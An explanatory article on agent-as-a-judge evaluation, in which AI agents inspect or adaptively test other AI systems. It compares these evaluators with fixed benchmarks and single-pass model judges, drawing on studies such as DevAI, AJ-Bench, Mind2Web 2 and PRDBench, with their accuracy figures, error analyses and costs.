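# Agent-as-a-judge evaluation: how AI agents test and grade other AI systems, compared with fixed benchmarks

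## Fixed benchmarks, model judges and evaluator agents

In agent-as-a-judge evaluation, one AI agent tests or grades another AI system. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It calls tools such as a file browser, a command line or a search engine, reads the results and uses them to choose its next step. Businesses use agents to write software, operate websites and do research. The same abilities allow an agent to inspect another system's work or test that system on new tasks. An agent that does this is called an evaluator agent, and the system it evaluates is its target.

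A fixed benchmark, the older method, is a set of test items and a scoring rule that its makers settle before testing and apply unchanged to every system. Examples include question sets with answer keys and programming tasks with automated tests. Fixed benchmarks suit work whose correct result can be specified in advance. For summaries, essays and other open-ended work, developers long relied on human graders, who are slow and expensive and often disagree. From about 2023, many turned to a model judge ("LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature), a language model that grades in one pass, using only the material its operator supplies.

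### Four ways to grade a saved chart

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to write a program that reads a table of monthly sales, draws a bar chart and saves it as an image in a folder named "results". After a few minutes, the agent sends a message that the chart is in the folder.

A fixed benchmark grades this with a short script, written before any target attempted the task. The script checks whether the folder contains a file named chart.png and prints pass or fail. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same folder. But it passes a blank image named chart.png and fails a good chart named sales.png. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) likewise describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern.

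A model judge reads the request, the program's code and the closing message. It may notice that the code draws a pie chart, which the script would miss. But it can't tell from the text whether an image is in the folder. The code and message can look fine even if the program crashed on its last line because the folder did not exist. Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of what an agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

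An agent judge is an evaluator agent that grades finished work by looking for evidence. It lists the folder, opens the image and compares the bars with the sales table. If the folder is empty, it can run the program and read the error. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents that operate software through the screen, describes an evaluator that works this way. When a target has exported a document as a PDF, the evaluator checks that the PDF exists, opens it and compares its contents with the source.

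An adaptive tester is an evaluator agent that chooses or writes each new test based on earlier results. After the target makes a good first chart, the tester might give it a table with a missing month. If the target gets that wrong, the tester tries two missing months, or text in a column of numbers, to find out how far the weakness extends.

### The contrast in symbols

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the difference between a model judge and an evaluator agent into a few lines of notation. In the survey's version of November 2026, a model judge is a single function:

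ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing being evaluated, which in the example is the program and the closing message. C is the context the operator supplies, such as the request and the grading instructions. J is the judge, whose only evidence for its verdict ŷ is x and C.

An evaluator agent repeats a cycle of action, observation and update before it reaches a verdict:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

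ŷ = g(s_T)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the chart example |
|---|---|---|
| t | The number of the step, counted from 0 | 0 for the first check |
| s_t | The state: everything on the evaluator's record before step t. The initial state s_0 holds x and any starting context | The request, the code, the closing message and the findings so far |
| π | The policy, which selects an action on the basis of the state; the sign ~ allows for chance in the selection | The language model and its instructions |
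| a_t | The action at step t | List the contents of the folder |
| Ω | The process that carries out the action and returns a result | The computer's file system |
| o_t | The observation that comes back | The folder is empty |
| u | The update rule, which works the action and its result into the next state | Add "folder empty" to the record |
| T | The point at which evaluation ends | After the judge has rerun the program and seen it crash |
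| g | The rule that turns the final state into a verdict | No saved chart, so fail |

When T = 0, the evaluator takes no action and the last line reduces to a verdict on x and C, which is the same as the model judge. The agent therefore adds only the observations.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much missing evidence affects a model judge by keeping the judge the same and changing only what it saw. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the matter. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in all three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. On a larger collection of claims, access to the source text raised the balanced accuracy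 of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing earns 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but did not close the gap. A judge without the source text can still use general knowledge, but it cannot tell from a claim alone whether the source supports it.

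The experiment by Kumar and colleagues supports giving judges more evidence more than it supports using agents, because the better-informed judges were still model judges, grading in one pass with more context. When an operator knows beforehand which document matters, adding it to the prompt costs less than running an agent. The case for an agent judge is strongest when nobody can assemble the right material in advance, or when the evidence exists only as the state of a computer, such as the contents of a folder.

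### Which test, what evidence, which verdict

Every evaluation needs a test, evidence and a way to reach a verdict. A designer can fix any of these in advance or let it adapt during the evaluation. Fixed benchmarks, model judges and evaluator agents differ in which of these they let adapt.

| Method | Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed scoring rule |
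| Model judge | Usually fixed | Fixed: the supplied material | A language model's single reading |
| Agent judge | Fixed: the work already exists | Can adapt to each finding | Drawn from the findings, often with a flexible stopping point |
| Adaptive tester | Adapts to earlier results | Fixed or adaptive | Fixed or adaptive |

The rows can overlap. A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks can use an agent judge to grade the results, and an adaptive tester can grade each answer with an ordinary answer key. "Fixed versus adaptive" therefore combines two questions, whether the tasks change and how the results are graded. If an agent judge gathers better evidence for grading, that is little reason to think that changing the tasks improves the test.

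*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a model judge with two kinds of evaluator agent. The targets were AI characters in a simulated household of five, and designers had written 32 criteria for good behaviour, covering areas such as emotional support and handling conflict. The model judge read recordings of the household. The agent judge could also search the recordings and reread events. The adaptive tester joined the simulation as a family member and created the situations it needed. For example, it asked another character to fetch a coffee and watched whether the coffee arrived. All three used the same language model and the same definitions of pass, fail and insufficient evidence.

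The model judge reached a pass or fail verdict in 56% of cases, the agent judge in 54% and the adaptive tester in 92%. Search tools did not improve the agent judge's coverage, because searching a recording cannot find a quarrel that never took place. They did help it find failures in the recordings. Of 144 failures that human graders had identified, the model judge caught 12, the agent judge 46 and the adaptive tester 87. The adaptive tester's overall agreement with the human labels was 70%, against 40% for the agent judge and 33% for the model judge. However, Ryu and colleagues counted every "insufficient evidence" answer as a miss, so a good part of that lead follows directly from coverage. This was one small simulation, but it shows why inspecting an existing record is different from running new tests to create one.

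### How one name came to cover both

The name comes from *Agent-as-a-Judge*, an October 2024 paper by Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues from Meta and the Saudi university KAUST, who modelled the phrase on "LLM-as-a-judge". Their agent judge graded the work of coding agents. Zhuge and colleagues point to very similar ideas in a post that Cognition, a maker of coding agents, had published three weeks earlier. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

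*Evaluation Agent* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, December 2024) separately introduced a multi-round tester for image and video generators, where a standard benchmark may require thousands of slow samples. The method is based on how a person might test a generator, by trying a few prompts, looking at the results and deciding what to try next. It chooses its test cases and scoring tools as it goes, whereas the usual benchmark fixes both in advance.

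Later writers grouped the two lines of work together. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, also applied the term "agent-as-a-judge" to panels of language models that debate a score. In January 2026, the first version of the survey by You and colleagues grouped the coding judge with Evaluation Agent and said that people in the field often use the word "agent" loosely. *Open Evaluation Agent* (2026), a successor to Zhang's system, lists the coding judge beside a system that writes and revises its own safety tests. Readers who see the term "agent-as-a-judge" therefore have to check whether the evaluator graded existing work or created new tests.

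### Degrees of control

Evaluator agents also differ in how much they decide for themselves, and You et al. distinguish three degrees. In prescribed execution, the designer specifies the steps, such as listing the folder, opening the newest image and deciding whether it shows a bar chart. In input-conditioned planning, the evaluator reads the task and plans its steps before carrying them out, so a request for labelled axes would add a check of the labels. In observation-driven revision, the evaluator can change its plan in response to what it finds. If the folder is empty, for example, it reads the program's log, finds that the chart was saved in a different folder, opens it there and decides whether the wrong location counts as a failure. Even a simple rule such as "if the folder is empty, rerun the program" counts as observation-driven, because the next step depends on what the last one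 found.

One system can combine these modes, and the survey counts all of them as agent-as-a-judge if at least one check produces a finding that the verdict uses. A web search that always runs before the judgement qualifies. Five copies of a model that score the same answer and vote do not qualify, because none of them checks anything specific or reads another's findings. This definition is broad enough to include procedures whose steps never change, which are more like a benchmark script with a language model attached than an investigator.

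Giving an evaluator more freedom does not always improve its judgments. The coding judge of Zhuge and colleagues performed best without its planning and memory modules. Each additional decision gives the evaluator another chance to make a mistake. As You and colleagues point out, it can check the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and still produce a verdict that looks well supported.

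### What "reliable" can mean

People who call one evaluation method more reliable than another may have any of three properties in mind.

One way to assess a judge is to measure its agreement with a trusted reference, usually human judgement. Zhuge and colleagues broke each task into requirements, which are conditions that can be checked separately, such as whether a results folder contains images of a stated resolution. Their alignment rate (unrelated to AI alignment) is the share of requirement verdicts on which a judge matches the consensus of human experts. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with success and failure labels on 516 records of agents' work. Such figures can be no more reliable than the reference. Before Zhuge's three experts discussed their verdicts and reached a consensus, pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of verdicts.

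Reliability can also mean getting the same result when a test is repeated. Targets vary from run to run, whatever the grader. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while by the same arithmetic its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is over 98%. A model judge or an agent judge adds more variation, because a language model may grade the same work differently twice and an adaptive tester may set a different test each time. A fixed script removes the variation that comes from the test and the grader, but not the target's. Consistent results can still be wrong, as with the script that passes a blank image every time.

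The remaining sense is how well a test predicts behaviour outside it. A buyer usually wants to know how a system will handle next month's sales table and rarely cares about the one in the benchmark. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats this as a statistical problem, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate "generalized accuracy" with a margin of uncertainty. Generalized accuracy means accuracy over the wider range of questions that the test items represent. But NIST also wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The same difficulty applies to evaluators. You et al. warn that a judge with a high score on a standard set of answer pairs may still bring no gain when developers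 use it to pick the best of several answers or to train a model.

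## How an agent judge checks finished work

Zhuge and colleagues built an agent judge for coding agents and published its parts, its prompts and a test of what each part contributes. The judge receives the user's request, a list of requirements and the folder of files that the coding agent left behind. In some runs it also receives the coding agent's trajectory, a step-by-step record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The judge takes one requirement at a time, gathers evidence on it and returns "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short reason.

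### The DevAI tasks

Zhuge and colleagues created a benchmark, DevAI, to test the judge. Each of its 55 tasks asks a coding agent to build a small AI program, such as a sales forecaster or a tool that recognises emotion in recorded speech. Together, the tasks have 365 requirements, each a yes-or-no condition, and 125 preferences. The preferences are vaguer, for example that a generated image should look appealing.

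Two features of this design make judging easier than it would be in ordinary use. The requests specify the location and file name of each output, so the judge can find it. The requirements also mostly concern whether a component exists, and rarely how well it works. For example, a forecasting system that makes poor predictions can meet every requirement if it saves its model, plots and report in the right places.

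In task 51, which Zhuge and colleagues adapted from a demonstration by Cognition, the user wants images with a word hidden in them. The method comes from a blog post, "Hidden in Plain Sight". The task has three requirements:

- R0: follow the post's instructions to set up the image-generating script in src/visualize.py.
- R1: save the images in results/ at 1080p resolution. This depends on R0.
- R2: create control images that contain the text "FUTURE" and save them in results/. This depends on R1.

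Because R1 and R2 depend on R0, they count as failures if R0 fails, even if the results folder holds perfect images. Human experts found that GPT-Pilot, a coding agent, met 44.8% of the DevAI requirements when each was judged on its own, but only 29.0% when requirements with failed prerequisites also counted as failures.

### From a file tree to a verdict

Zhuge and colleagues imitated the way human graders work and began with eight modules.

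| Module | What it does | Possible use in task 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Maps the project's files, its code modules and the links between them | Find a src folder and a results folder |
| Locate | Picks the files that a requirement refers to, five at most | Choose src/visualize.py for R0 |
| Read | Opens files in 33 formats, including code, images, video and documents | Open the script, then the images |
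| Search | Finds the three code snippets that best match the requirement | Find the lines that set the image size |
| Retrieve | Extracts the relevant steps from the trajectory | Find the last run of the script and any error message |
| Ask | Puts the evidence and the requirement to a language model, which gives the verdict | Decide whether the script meets R0 |
| Memory | Supplies the judge's earlier verdicts | Bring up the R0 verdict while judging R1 |
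| Planning | Chooses and orders the next actions | Look at the images before the code |

For R0, the judge can easily locate the file because the requirement contains its path. It opens src/visualize.py and asks the language model whether the script follows the blog post. None of the eight modules browses the web, so unless the supplied files include the post's text, the model has to rely on what it already knows about the technique or accept a script that looks plausible.

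R1 is the only one of the three that an ordinary script could check on its own, by reading each image's dimensions. R2 requires the judge to look at the pictures. Suppose the target left thirty trial images in the results folder and only two contain "FUTURE". The locate module returns at most five paths, so it could easily miss both. The language model would then examine five other images, correctly report that none contains the word, and fail a target that did what the user asked.

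The judge also has no module for running the target's code, so it has to check whether the script works by looking for saved output or for errors in the trajectory. It can't distinguish a working script from one that ran earlier but would now crash on the user's machine.

### What each module added

To measure how much each module contributed, Zhuge and colleagues added the modules one by one and compared the judge's verdicts on a coding agent called OpenHands with the human consensus. If a module markedly lowered agreement, they removed it before adding the next.

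| Module added | Alignment rate |
|---|---|
| Ask alone | 65.03% |
| Graph | 75.95% |
| Read | 82.24% |
| Locate | 90.44% |
| Search | 86.06% |
| Retrieve, with search removed | 90.16% |
| Planning | 88.52% |
| Memory | 87.97% |

Together, the graph, read and locate components raised the rate by 25 points. All three supply evidence without changing the final question put to the language model. This fits the earlier finding that missing material limits a judge more than its underlying model does.

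Adding search lowered the judge's score below the 90.44% it reached without search. The search ranked snippets of code by the words they shared with the requirement, and two other ranking methods also lowered the score. Zhuge and colleagues attribute this to the size of the projects. A typical DevAI project has a few hundred lines of code, which a language model can read whole, so selecting three snippets adds little except noise. They expect search to help in larger projects, where the model can't read everything.

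The retrieve module, which brings in the trajectory, changed the result on OpenHands by about one verdict in 365. It helped more on GPT-Pilot, raising the alignment rate from 83.88% to 86.61%, but only when the judge read the right part of a long trajectory. Cutting the beginning kept the whole gain, while cutting the end lowered the rate to 82.51%, below the rate with no trajectory, because the last steps contain most of the information about the final state of the target's work. Within a single step, cutting the middle was safest because error messages tend to come early in the output and the file paths they concern tend to come late.

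Zhuge and colleagues dropped planning because the plans were unstable. The judge collected different evidence from one requirement to the next, and the evidence was sometimes inconsistent. They dropped memory because earlier mistakes influenced later verdicts. For example, if the judge wrongly accepts R0 in task 51 and then reads that verdict while checking R1, the verdict gives it a reason to accept R1 too.

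These two results are weaker than their explanations imply. Compared with the 90.16% configuration, the judge got about six fewer of 365 verdicts right with planning and about eight fewer with memory, all on the work of a single target. The results justify leaving both modules out of this judge, but they hardly show that planning or memory harms agent judges in general. Errors can also still spread without memory, because under the dependency rule a judge that wrongly fails R0 also fails R1 and R2, whatever it finds in the results folder.

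### Rebuilding the environment

A folder of files preserves most of what a coding agent did, but other agents change things that a folder does not capture, such as database records or the layout of an open presentation. For AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues therefore rebuild the environment before the judge starts. They repeat the target's recorded actions in order in a fresh copy, until it reaches the state in which the target stopped. The judge then works in that copy with its own tools: 14 for files, 9 for databases, or 15 for office programs running on a separate cloud machine.

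The method depends on the same actions leading to the same state. Shi and colleagues excluded office tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows and kept only those whose final state was the same on repeated runs. Web searches cannot be replayed, so the judge visits the live pages instead. Shi and colleagues removed tasks about prices and travel because the answers change too fast. The benchmark thus covers tasks where the judge can see what the target saw, which is not possible for many real tasks.

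Even with a faithful copy, the judge has to decide how much of it to inspect. One target had to extract every 2024 date from a set of files into timeline.txt. The judge opened the list and a few of the source files, and confirmed that the listed dates appeared there. A spot check like this can expose an invented date, but the judge has to read all the files to rule out missing dates.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the judges' errors by cause. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, missing or wrong tool calls caused about 6% of the errors on in-depth web searches, 7% on file tasks and 9% on database tasks. Misreading tool output caused 40% to 56%, and nearly all the rest came from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. In two of the three office programs, the share of errors caused by omitting a necessary tool call was higher, at about a fifth, but each program had only 24 to 42 trajectories,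 so those shares are based on few cases.

Three of the published cases show how differently a judge can fail after opening the right files:

- A target had to fix a bug in a neural network called VoteNet, where one layer expected 256 inputs and should have expected 512. The target made an unrelated change. The judge read the whole file, faulty line included, but spent its effort tracing the effects of the unrelated change and never checked the layer's size.
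- Another target had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, and left one copy of each behind. The judge found all seven pairs and considered the strict reading, under which no copy may stay. It then accepted the work because the looser reading was "defensible". The benchmark's own script applies the strict one.
- A third target had to find a mathematics paper and rename it answer.html. It read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge looked for answer.html, found that it did not exist and wrote as much, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of output before its final answer, or that the software picked up an earlier one.

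Better tools would not have prevented any of these errors. The second is partly a disagreement about what the user meant, and a clearer requirement would have settled it with less work than gathering more evidence.

### Judges built around a rubric

The DevAI judge applies the same modules to every task, whereas *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives each task its own judge. Its 130 tasks require AI search systems to use the live web and take a person 18 minutes on average. An example is furnishing a room from a shop's current catalogue within a budget. No answer key can cover such a task, because the catalogue changes and many answers are acceptable. The judge's makers do know in advance what conditions a good answer must meet, so they write these into a rubric, a structured list of marking criteria.

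The rubric has the shape of a tree. The task as a whole is at the top, and it divides into parts and then into single checks that earn 0 or 1. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest 603. Some nodes are critical, which means that failing one fails the node above it. The others earn partial credit. For a node v with children u, the score s(v) is:

- 0, if any critical child scores below 1;
- the average of the non-critical children's scores, if every critical child scores 1 and v has at least one non-critical child;
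- 1, if every child is critical and scores 1.

Suppose a user asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, and the budget is critical but the individual pieces are not. An answer that stays within the budget and gets three pieces right scores 0.6, while one that exceeds the budget scores 0. Each piece has its own conditions, all critical, so a wardrobe with the right price but the wrong width scores 0. A node can also be sequential. If the task is to find a certain paper and then its first author's email address, an answer with the wrong paper automatically fails the email check.

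Two tools, both running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, check the answer. The Extractor pulls out names, prices and web addresses. The Verifier compares each statement with the text and a screenshot of the page that the answer cites. A Python script determines the order of the checks, so this judge has much less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. This is what You and colleagues call prescribed execution.

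The approach moves the risk of error from judging to writing the rubric. You et al. call this problem "upstream lock-in", because a later check can only work with what an earlier stage has passed on. If the rubric's writer marks a minor condition as critical, every target that misses it gets 0, and even an accurate Verifier cannot correct this. Nor can it correct a price that the Extractor copied wrongly. Gou et al. had a language model draft and debug the scripts, then had people revise them in two stages. Building the tasks and judges took more than 1,000 hours of human work.

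To test the judges, a person who had not helped build them reviewed the rubrics for 15 tasks and repeated 720 individual checks by hand. The reviewer approved all 15 rubrics, with small reservations about partial credit in two. The reviewer and the judge disagreed on 35 checks. An experienced developer of the judges went through these with the reviewer, and they attributed 27 to the reviewer's mistakes. Of the other eight disagreements, four arose because the judge's software had not opened a collapsed section of a web page that contained the necessary information, three because the Verifier was too strict or too lenient, and one because the cited sources contradicted each other. Gou and colleagues set that last case aside and report that 99.03% of the checks were correct.

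That figure is probably somewhat high. The second look covered only cases where the judge and the reviewer disagreed, so it would have missed any errors they both made, and the reviewer made at least 27 errors. Still, most of the judge's confirmed errors occurred because it failed to reach the evidence, and language models seem to answer narrow questions about a single web page well.

A judge can check a citation correctly and still approve a false statement, because it tests whether the cited page supports the claim and assumes that the page is accurate. When one source gave 2016 for a date and another gave 2017, a single supporting source was enough for a pass. In an AJ-Bench task about film release dates, the user asked for credible sources, but one target cited a Reddit forum for film rumours. Finding the date on that page would confirm the citation but would not show that the source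 is credible.

### Judges that run tests

In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judge runs the target's code. The paper's benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects and 1,258 checks, each with a command to run and a description of the expected result. One project is a program that calculates a site for a logistics centre to serve McDonald's restaurants in the Chinese province of Anhui. An ordinary automated test checks that the site's coordinates lie in a plausible range. For another check, the judge runs the program, opens the map it draws and looks for blue dots marking the restaurants, a red dot marking the centre, axis labels and a legend.

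Running code produces better evidence than reading it, but the judge can still misread the result. In one project, the program being graded had to import records from a spreadsheet file. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, ran the program with prepared input and gave it 1 point out of 2 because the log differed from the expected text. A judge that Fu and colleagues had trained to grade such projects first read the specification and the file template. It then ran the same program, recognised the output as equivalent and gave 2 points, as the human graders had. Across the experiment, reading files made up less than 5% of GPT-5.2's tool calls, while writing files and running commands made up almost 70%.

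The prepared commands work only if the target's program has the interface the tests expect. Fu and colleagues also let targets organise their code freely and had the judge rewrite the tests to fit. The gaps between targets shrank, and it became hard to tell whether the target's code or the judge's rewriting had caused a test to fail. They therefore recommend the fixed interface for comparing targets.

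### Choosing tools and keeping notes

These designs differ in how the judge comes to use a particular tool. You et al. distinguish four ways, each letting the evidence influence the choice more than the one before.

| Way of choosing | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The type of case determines the tool; a mathematical claim, for example, goes to a calculator or solver | The judge misclassifies the case and runs the wrong check |
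| Evidence-triggered | The judge relies on the supplied material and searches only when support looks thin | A confident judge sees no need to search |
| Observation-guided | The result of one tool call shapes the next | One misread result misdirects the checks that follow |
| Active probing | The judge runs a new test or acts in the environment to produce evidence | The judge's own test is faulty, or its action changes what it is inspecting |

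The failures in the last column follow from how each method works, but there is little published evidence on how often they occur. AJ-Bench's breakdown suggests that judges rarely choose the wrong tool but often misread the result. If that holds more widely, observation-guided judges would be the most affected, because they base each step on their reading of the previous result. They can also recover in ways that a fixed sequence can't, such as by looking elsewhere when a folder turns out to be empty.

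A judge also needs a way to stop. Fu and colleagues describe an untrained model that had to check whether a project came with clear instructions. It gave the right score but then called the exit command about 170 times, and produced 347 messages where their trained judge needed 9. A step limit prevents this waste but may cut off a judge before it finishes checking.

The DevAI judge worked without memory, but later systems use several forms of it. You et al. distinguish notes that a judge keeps during one evaluation, stored items such as image details that it can reopen, and lessons carried over from earlier cases. Most current judges keep only short notes. Such notes are hard to avoid in a long inspection, and the main danger, which Zhuge et al. encountered, is that later steps treat an early mistake as settled.

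If a judge stores lessons from earlier cases, the order in which it tests targets can affect their scores, which makes the targets harder to compare. For example, a judge that has stored the typical faults of its first ten targets will look for those faults in the eleventh. Clearing the judge's memory between targets, or freezing it before the first one, removes this effect.

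## How accurate agent judges are, and what they cost

Researchers measure the value of an agent judge's extra inspection by having it and a model judge grade the same finished work, then comparing their grades with careful human ones. Zhuge and colleagues did this on DevAI in 2024, and Shi and colleagues did it more broadly in 2026. The agent judge beat the model judge in both studies. It often lost on other test sets, mainly because they contain little for an agent to find.

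### Three coding agents and three human graders

Zhuge and colleagues gave the 55 DevAI tasks to three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. All three ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and had half an hour per task. Three experts independently judged whether each requirement was met, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They concluded that MetaGPT met 22% of the requirements, GPT-Pilot 45% and OpenHands 43%, counting a requirement as met even if its prerequisites were not.

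The table gives each judge's alignment rate with that consensus.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, without trajectory | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| Model judge, with trajectory | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Agent judge, without trajectory | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
| Single expert, average of three | 89.34% | 84.88% | 85.70% |
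| Best single expert | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |

The agent judge led the model judge in every column, by as much as 30 points. The rows without the trajectory are probably the better guide to ordinary use, because trajectories are hard to get. Zhuge and colleagues had to add their own recording code to the coding agents to obtain them, and they describe such data as nearly inaccessible in practice.

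When given the trajectory, the agent judge also did better than the average expert on all three systems, which led Zhuge and colleagues to suggest that it could be more useful than a lone human grader. But one expert lowered the human average, agreeing with the consensus on 76% to 83% of verdicts, while the other two agreed on 87% to 93%. The agent judge was about level with those two on MetaGPT and OpenHands and nearly three points behind them on GPT-Pilot. Its lead over the best expert on OpenHands was one or two verdicts out of 365. With that many requirements, an alignment rate near 90% has a margin of error of at least three points either way.

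### Why rare successes flatter a judge that says "no"

A judge can have a high alignment rate even if it can barely recognise success. MetaGPT failed 78% of its requirements, so a program that always printed "unsatisfied" would have an alignment rate of 78% on its work. The model judge's rate of 84% is only six points higher.

The published totals make it possible to separate agreement about successes from agreement about failures. Let h be the share of requirements that the humans accepted, j the share that the judge accepted, and b the share that both accepted. The humans alone accepted h − b and the judge alone accepted j − b. These are all the disagreements, so the alignment rate is:

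a = 1 − (h − b) − (j − b)

which gives

b = (a + h + j − 1) / 2

When the model judge graded OpenHands without the trajectory, a = 0.6038, h = 0.4289 and j = 0.1147. So b is about 0.074, and the judge accepted 0.074 / 0.4289, or 17%, of the requirements that OpenHands had met. The following table shows the same calculation for the other cases.

| Target | Judge (no trajectory) | Alignment rate | Met requirements accepted | Unmet requirements rejected | Balanced accuracy |
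|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Always "no" | 57% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| OpenHands | Model judge | 60% | 17% | 93% | 0.55 |
| OpenHands | Agent judge | 90% | 89% | 92% | 0.90 |
| MetaGPT | Always "no" | 78% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| MetaGPT | Model judge | 84% | 58% | 92% | 0.75 |
| MetaGPT | Agent judge | 89% | 81% | 91% | 0.86 |

The two judges rejected unmet requirements equally well. Almost all of the difference between them was in how often they recognised met requirements, as would be expected if the model judge rejected a requirement whenever it lacked access to the relevant file. On MetaGPT, the agent judge accepted 81% of the met requirements and the model judge 58%, but their alignment rates differed by only four points because few requirements were met.

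Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report precision (the share of accepted requirements that were met) and recall (the share of met requirements that the judge accepted). On OpenHands, the agent judge outperformed each single expert on this measure too.

### A reference made by the graders themselves

The three experts were authors of the paper. Each pair initially disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of verdicts, partly because the experts followed different rules. One tried to run the code and passed a requirement if the program did what it should, while another only read the code. They had deliberately started with minimal instructions to capture the variation in ordinary human grading.

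In the second round, the experts argued only about the verdicts they had disagreed on and trusted the unanimous ones. A mistake that all three made therefore stayed in the reference, and if the agent judge got that requirement right, its verdict counted as an error in the alignment rate.

The human experts in the table also had an advantage over the judge, because they helped write the consensus and their own verdicts were likely to end up in it. This applies most to the majority vote, which differs from the consensus only where discussion overturned it. Its 94% to 95% means that the experts seldom overturned a majority view, but it doesn't measure how often the majority was right.

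The agent judge also had an advantage, because Zhuge and colleagues decided which of its modules to keep by comparing alignment rates on OpenHands against the same consensus. The 90% on OpenHands therefore partly reflects fitting the judge to the test, and the rates on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot are fairer estimates for a new target. A better study would have used separate experts to set the reference, and tasks not used to design the judge.

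### The bill for DevAI

The experts reported spending 58 hours grading separately and 28.5 hours in discussion. Zhuge and colleagues valued these 86.5 hours at $1,297.50, using a rate of $15 an hour, which they call a minimum wage. The agent judge took 118 minutes and used $30.58 of language-model calls, about 2.3% of the time and 2.4% of the cost.

Fifteen dollars an hour is too little to hire experts in AI development. At an assumed $100 an hour, the human grading would cost $8,650, and the judge would cost about 0.35% of that. But the human bill covers a panel of three and a long debate, and the panel's verdicts were better than the judge's. Since the judge is about as accurate as one person, it is fairer to compare it with one person grading alone, which took 19.3 hours on average.

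| Who grades | Time | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts with discussion | 86.5 hours | $1,297.50 | $8,650 |
| One expert, no discussion | 19.3 hours | $290 | $1,933 |
| Agent judge | 118 minutes | $30.58 | $30.58 |
| Model judge | 11 minutes | $29.63 | $29.63 |

On that basis, the agent judge is about 63 times cheaper than a $100-an-hour expert. It also costs little compared with the work it grades. Running one coding agent through all 55 tasks cost $211 on average, so running all three cost about $630.

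The model judge was over ten times faster than the agent judge but cost only 95 cents less. Zhuge et al. explain that the agent judge selects the relevant files, whereas the model judge's input included material it didn't need, which added to its cost. The near-equal price therefore depends on the projects being small and the model judge receiving everything. You et al. warn that an agent's costs compound when later checks depend on earlier ones. Shi et al., who found agent judging substantially more expensive, tested only two models with tools across their whole benchmark.

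These sums exclude the labour of writing 365 requirements and checking the judge's accuracy. Zhuge and colleagues needed the 86.5 hours of human grading for that check. A team with a different kind of task would have to pay for some human grading again, though it could check only a sample.

### The same model with and without tools

DevAI covers one kind of work and three targets. AJ-Bench, which Shi and colleagues released in April 2026, covers 155 tasks and 516 trajectories: 183 from web searches, 229 from work on files and databases, and 104 from office programs. People labelled most of the web searches, and a majority vote of six language models labelled the 27 broadest ones. In the other areas, existing test scripts produced the initial labels and people checked those labels.

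Shi and colleagues score judges by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The results are reported on a scale of 0 to 100. The design isolates the effect of tools better than DevAI's does, because the same language model judges the same work with and without them.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.00 | 72.41 |
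| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.49 | 77.34 |
| GPT-5 | 61.02 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.79 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.05 | not tested |

Tools raised the score by about 13 points for both models. With them, GPT-5 mini scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but still lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which opened no files. The paper's claim that its agent judges consistently outperform the best model judges therefore holds only for DeepSeek. Either a better model or a set of tools would have been a worthwhile purchase. All five models date from 2025, so the absolute scores are probably more out of date than the difference tools made.

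Four other models judged three of the seven task categories with and without tools. Tools improved 11 of the 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the four, gained 12 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on file tasks and 4 on broad web searches.

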